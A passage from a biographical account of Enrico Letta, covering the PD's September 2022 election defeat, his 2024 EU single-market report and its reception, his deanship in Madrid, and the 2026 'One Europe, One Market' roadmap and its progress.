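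Letta had treated the second pact as an electoral agreement that the voting system made necessary, not as a programme for government. That was a reasonable view of the law, but it made his refusal of Five Star harder to explain. Five Star's behaviour towards Draghi was no obstacle if parties could share candidates without agreeing on a government. A test of loyalty to Draghi would have excluded the Greens and Left more clearly than Conte, who had supported Draghi's government for most of its term.

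### The defeat of September 2022

The PD's slogan was "Choose", and Letta presented the election as a choice between himself and Meloni. He debated her on *Corriere della Sera*'s website and warned that under the right Italy could slip into Europe's second division with Poland and Hungary, a remark that annoyed the Polish ambassador. His programme included a minimum wage, same-sex marriage, legal cannabis and easier citizenship for immigrants' children who had studied in Italy. His framing of the election depended on voters seeing only two serious options, but many saw more.

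| | Share of Chamber vote | Constituencies won (of 147) | Chamber seats (of 400) | Senate seats (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-right | 43.8% | 121 | 237 | 115 |
| Centre-left | 26.1% | 12 | 84 | 44 |
| Five Star | 15.4% | 10 | 52 | 28 |
| Action–Italia Viva | 7.8% | 0 | 21 | 9 |

The right won 12.3 million votes, barely more than the 12.2 million that had left it well short of a majority in 2018. Five Star, however, lost 6.4 million votes, and turnout fell from 73% to 64%. The PD won 19.1%, about the same share as in 2018, but from fewer voters because turnout was lower. If the 2018 centre-left total includes the left-wing list that ran separately that year, the centre-left lost almost 1.3 million votes. So Letta did not lose many voters to the right, but he failed to win over the millions leaving Five Star, many of whom stayed at home.

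Letta might have denied the right a majority by allying with Five Star. The centre-left and Five Star together had 41.5% of the vote, only 2.3 points less than the right. The right won 116 Chamber seats outside the constituencies, so it needed 85 constituencies for a majority, and it might not have won that many in so close a race. With Calenda's list instead of Five Star, the centre-left would have had 33.9%, still ten points behind. All three together had 49.3%, 5.5 points more than the right, but such an alliance was never likely because Calenda would not even run with the Greens.

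This arithmetic overstates the alliance's support because it assumes that every voter would have followed their party into it. Five Star was polling at around 10% when the campaign began, and it probably recovered partly because Conte was free to attack the PD from the left. An alliance would also have lost some moderate PD voters to Calenda. Critics who blame Letta for breaking with Five Star are right that he gave up his best chance of denying Meloni a majority, but denying her one would more likely have produced a deadlocked parliament than a centre-left government.

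The day after the vote, Letta said Meloni was going to govern because Conte had brought Draghi down. He was right about the timing, since there would have been no election until 2023 without the July crisis. However, the League and Forza Italia had also abandoned Draghi, and Conte's role does not explain why the right could put aside its quarrel over Draghi in a week and the centre-left could not. Letta also called the electoral law the worst ever made. It did magnify his defeat, giving the right 59% of the Chamber for 44% of the vote, but the PD had voted for it in 2017, and its nickname, the Rosatellum, came from Ettore Rosato, who then led the PD's deputies.

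Letta said he would not stand for the leadership again and stayed on while the party organised the contest. Bonaccini, one of those who had called Letta back from Paris, was the favourite and won the vote among party members. But Elly Schlein beat him with about 54% of the vote in the primary of 26 February 2023, which was also open to non-members. Schlein, then 37, had left the PD in 2015 in protest at Renzi's leadership and had entered parliament in 2022 as an independent on Letta's list. She took over from Letta on 12 March, and he kept his seat in the Chamber.

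## The single-market report and the deanship in Madrid, 2023–2026

On 30 June 2023, less than four months after Letta gave up the PD leadership, the European Council asked for an independent report on the future of the single market by March 2024. On 15 September Spain, Belgium and the European Commission announced that Letta would write it. Spain and Belgium took part because they held consecutive six-month presidencies of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate and pass EU laws with the European Parliament. The Belgian prime minister, Alexander De Croo, gave Letta the assignment, according to the Jacques Delors Institute's *Enrico Letta receives a European mandate to think about the future* (2023).

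They did not explain the choice. The announcement, news.belgium's *Enrico Letta takes responsibility for the Report* (2023), describes him only as a former Italian head of government. But he was an obvious candidate because he was president of the Jacques Delors Institute, whose founder had launched the single market, and as a minister he had written some of the market's rules into Italian law. Mario Monti had produced the last such report in 2010, a year before he too became Italy's prime minister.

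Letta had support for his work on the report from Belgium's economy ministry, from his old institute in Rome, AREL, and from the network of institutes named after Delors. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization who had been Delors's chief of staff at the Commission, coordinated the network's help.

Between September 2023 and April 2024 Letta visited 65 European cities and took part in more than 400 meetings. He consulted every national government, the political groups in the European Parliament, employers, trade unions and the countries hoping to join the EU. After these travels he complained in *Much more than a Market* (2024), his own shorter version of the report, that high-speed lines had stayed within national borders except between Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam, and that not even Brussels, Strasbourg and Luxembourg were connected. This is a slight exaggeration, since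 high-speed trains also run from Paris to Frankfurt and Barcelona. He missed the March deadline by a few weeks and presented the report at the European Council of 17–18 April 2024.

### What he proposed

When Delors designed the single market in 1985, governments kept finance, energy and electronic communications largely out of it because they thought these sectors too strategic to share. Letta argued that this choice now holds Europe back because companies that grew in protected national markets are too small to compete with American and Chinese ones. In telecoms, for example, the average European operator has 5 million subscribers, against 107 million in the United States and 467 million in China.

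He acknowledged that some things had changed since 1985. His own gas decree of 2000 had put an EU energy directive into effect, and he credited EU telecoms rules with lowering prices. But there were still 27 national telecoms markets, each with its own regulator and way of assigning radio frequencies.

Letta also gave figures for telecoms investment per person, adjusted for GDP: €104 in Europe in 2021, €110 in China, €150 in the United States and €260 in Japan. These figures don't fit his argument very well, because Chinese operators are more than ninety times the size of European ones but invest hardly any more on this measure. Size therefore can't be the main explanation for the gap with Japan or the United States.

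For each of the three sectors, he wanted an EU authority to handle cross-border matters and national authorities to handle the rest, and he set out a timetable running to 2029. He also wanted the EU to legislate more through regulations, which apply directly in every country, and less through directives, to which governments often add extra national requirements.

The report covers a great deal else, including defence, health and enlargement, but three of its ideas have shaped the debate since.

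- The fifth freedom would add research, innovation and education to the four freedoms. Letta wanted knowledge to move across the EU as easily as goods do, and he left it to the next Commission to write an action plan.
- The 28th regime would be an optional EU-wide set of business rules that a company could choose instead of one of the 27 national systems. He proposed to set it out in a European Code of Business Law.
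- The Savings and Investments Union would integrate EU financial markets so that more European savings are invested in Europe. He put private savings in the EU at €33 trillion and said that about €300 billion of families' savings leaves each year, mainly for the United States.

The €300 billion is a little under 1% of the €33 trillion. Letta wrote that Europeans hold most of the €33 trillion in cash and deposits. That share seems too high, because in 2025 the Commission put household bank deposits at about €10 trillion. A lot of money could still be invested differently, but much less of it is idle than he implied.

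The Savings and Investments Union was also a new name for the Capital Markets Union, which the EU had pursued for a decade without much success. Letta thought it had failed partly because it looked like an end in itself, so he tied the new version to things voters might want the money for, above all the green and digital transition. He proposed measures including a long-term savings product that would enrol people automatically, stronger powers for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and a single name for the bonds that different EU institutions issue.

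Letta also called for a "freedom to stay". According to a group of experts he cited, about 135 million people, nearly a third of the EU's population, live in places that have slowly fallen behind over two decades. For them, free movement can mean having to leave home to find work or a decent school. Letta wanted regional funding and public services to let them choose whether to move.

Letta treats AI in his report as one technology among several. *Research, innovation and data*, from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, lists it with quantum computing, biotech, bio-robotics and space among the fields in which he wants a strong European technological infrastructure. Berg and Meyers (2024), in *Enrico Letta's report*, add that he wants Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers, mostly American, in areas including AI. They also report that he includes the AI Act, which the European Parliament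 had passed a month before the report, among several digital laws he calls "crucial steps". He does not mention AI in the shorter version of the report.

### "Less than an agenda"

Most early reactions were friendly. The European Banking Federation supported Letta's vision, the Party of European Socialists called the report a wake-up call, and the liberal group in the European Parliament found it thorough and timely. The fifth freedom had a more mixed reception. Bruegel found constructive and innovative ideas in the report, but Science|Business (2024) reported that a leading member of the European Parliament feared it could lead to a top-down approach to science.

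Berg and Meyers made the most detailed criticism, in a paper for the Centre for European Reform, a think tank that broadly favours European integration. The paper was subtitled "More than a market, but less than an agenda". They thought most of Letta's ideas were sensible but familiar, and complained that he left governments to decide which ideas mattered most and what to give up for them.

Their best example is mergers. When two companies want to merge, the Commission asks which market they compete in. Letta suggested that in some sectors it should treat the whole EU as that market. Berg and Meyers pointed out that when two mobile networks in the same country merged, the Commission would then have to assume that a foreign network would step in if prices rose. At present a foreign network probably wouldn't, because the barriers that Letta himself describes remain. Margrethe Vestager, then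 the competition commissioner, also rejected the idea. The objection seems right, because customers would pay higher prices unless governments created a European telecoms market first.

Berg and Meyers's argument about savings is less convincing. Europe exports more than it imports, so it necessarily builds up assets abroad. In national accounts, saving minus domestic investment equals the current-account surplus, which is mostly the trade surplus. They concluded that keeping the money at home would require more consumption, not more saving. But Europeans could also save as much as before and invest more of it at home, as Letta wanted. The criticism does count against his automatic savings product, since extra saving would also go abroad unless European investment rose with it.

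They also doubted that giving EU bonds a single name would make them a rival to national debt, since the EU had issued about €500 billion, against more than €3 trillion for France alone. They thought his plan to make governments contribute part of their national subsidies to European projects had little chance. Large countries can outspend small ones and have no reason to give up that advantage, while the Netherlands and Sweden dislike both national and European subsidies.

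Letta set dates for most of his measures for the three sectors, but he did not say which measures to keep if governments refused the whole package. Berg and Meyers hoped that Mario Draghi would be clearer about this in his report on European competitiveness. Letta had written his own report partly as a contribution to Draghi's, which came out in September 2024 and soon overshadowed it.

### Madrid

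In late 2024 Letta became dean of the School of Politics, Economics and Global Affairs at IE University, a private Spanish university with campuses in Madrid and Segovia. On 20 December he resigned from the Chamber of Deputies, the second time he had given up a seat there and gone to run a school abroad. The IE school teaches much the same subjects as PSIA in Paris, but it also takes undergraduates.

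He is still president of the Jacques Delors Institute and of AREL. According to IE University, he also chairs the Diplomatic Forum of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that tries to foresee how new science will affect international relations. None of these posts gives him power over EU law, so his influence on the single market since 2024 has depended on persuading those who have that power.

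### One Europe, One Market

The Commission took up some of his ideas quickly. In 2025 it published a strategy for a Savings and Investments Union, the name he had given it, and a separate strategy for the single market, which he had also asked for. By the start of 2026, however, little of this had become law.

On 12 February 2026 Letta addressed the EU's leaders at an informal meeting at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium. He proposed a "One Market Act", an agreement between the EU institutions to pass the necessary measures by fast track between 2026 and 2028. He had reduced the report to three sectors (finance, energy and connectivity) and three supporting measures (the fifth freedom, the 28th regime and the freedom to stay), which made it much closer to an agenda. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and António Costa, the president of the European Council, spoke well of the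 plan afterwards, according to AREL's *Informal European Council, February 12, 2026* (2026).

The European Council endorsed the plan in March, and in April the Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed a roadmap called "One Europe, One Market". In *Letta*, an interview for Euronews, Grobe and Vasques count 42 reforms in the roadmap, each with a deadline. Letta told them that things had sped up in the previous three months and partly credited Donald Trump, whose threats to seize Greenland he called "a big wake-up call".

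The institutions review their progress every quarter. They published the first review, *A solid start* (2026), in June and the second on 15 October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders push for historic Single Market overhaul by 2027* (2026), von der Leyen promised in the second review a "historic overhaul" of the single market by the end of 2027, and the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, whose country then held the Council presidency, spoke of "strong progress". The end of 2027 is earlier than Letta had asked for. However, the institutions were assessing their own work, and a signed roadmap does not oblige ministers or members of the European Parliament to vote for anything in it.

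On 18 March 2026, the Commission proposed EU Inc., its version of the 28th regime, a European legal form open to any company. It chose a regulation, as Letta would have wanted. But the proposal deals with company law, which covers how a company is set up, raises money and takes decisions, and leaves tax and employment law largely to the member states. Letta's business code was meant to replace more of the differing national laws.

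The Council narrowed it further when it adopted its negotiating position on 23 October. Founders could still register a company online within two days for at most €100, but ministers left out the central register that the Commission had planned, according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026). The think tank Friends of Europe had warned in *One Europe, One Market* (2026), a campaign paper built on Letta's February plan, that without such a register the new regime could become little more than a coordinated sum of 27 national ones.

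Workers' rights are the other difficulty. In Germany, employees elect up to half the supervisory board of a large company, and a firm might use a European legal form to avoid such rules. Journal du Net's *Les Etats membres valident le principe d'EU Inc. et réclament des contrôles* (2026) reports that member states asked for more controls and respect for social rights. At the end of October, unions and some lawmakers were demanding further guarantees before they would let the proposal through (Euronews, *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?*, 2026). The EU had hoped to approve EU Inc. by the end of the year, along with the Industrial Accelerator Act, a law to support European industry. Ministers were still debating that act on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026).

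In finance, Letta had wanted the automatic savings product in place by 2025. The Commission instead recommended savings and investment accounts and left governments to create them. In April 2026 the transfer of more supervision to ESMA was still a proposal, and Friends of Europe was still calling for a law to bring EU bonds under one name. Those bonds should approach €1 trillion by the end of 2026, about twice the 2024 figure but far below France's debt.

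In telecoms, the Commission proposed letting an operator work in several countries after notifying just one national regulator. This would remove a lot of paperwork, but it wouldn't create the single European regulator that Letta had wanted the EU to move towards by 2025.

There has been more progress on energy. On 18 November 2026 the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to speed up permits for grids and renewables, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on grid package* (2026). In 2024 grid bottlenecks had forced producers to throw away 72 terawatt-hours of mostly renewable electricity, roughly what Austria uses in a year. Permits are only part of the problem. Friends of Europe put the investment needed by 2040 at €1.2 trillion and described the sharing of costs between countries as the most contested question.

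Of Letta's proposals, the fifth freedom has probably been carried out the least. Berg and Meyers called it mostly a rhetorical flourish in 2024. Two years later, its supporters still hoped that the EU's next research programme and a planned law on the European Research Area would give it practical content.

### Money for AI

Letta applied the same argument to AI at a conference in Bormio on 6 June 2026. He said the Americans had won on AI because they had put so much money into it, while each European country was launching its own plan with "peanuts" by comparison. He also credited the American willingness to fail and try again. His remedy was for governments and the European Parliament to approve the One Market plan quickly, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

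In these remarks he discussed investment, but not AI safety or how to regulate AI. He did approve of the AI Act in the 2024 report, but while listing digital laws, which gives little indication of what he thinks the risks are.

Letta was broadly right about the gap between European and American AI investment, though "peanuts" is unfair to France, where Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment in February 2025. Most of the American money is private too, so combining Europe's national plans would not be enough to match it. Letta's case depends on the Savings and Investments Union. If it let European savers and pension funds invest across the EU as easily as at home, more of their money might reach European AI companies, but they might also keep buying shares in American ones, which a single market would still allow.
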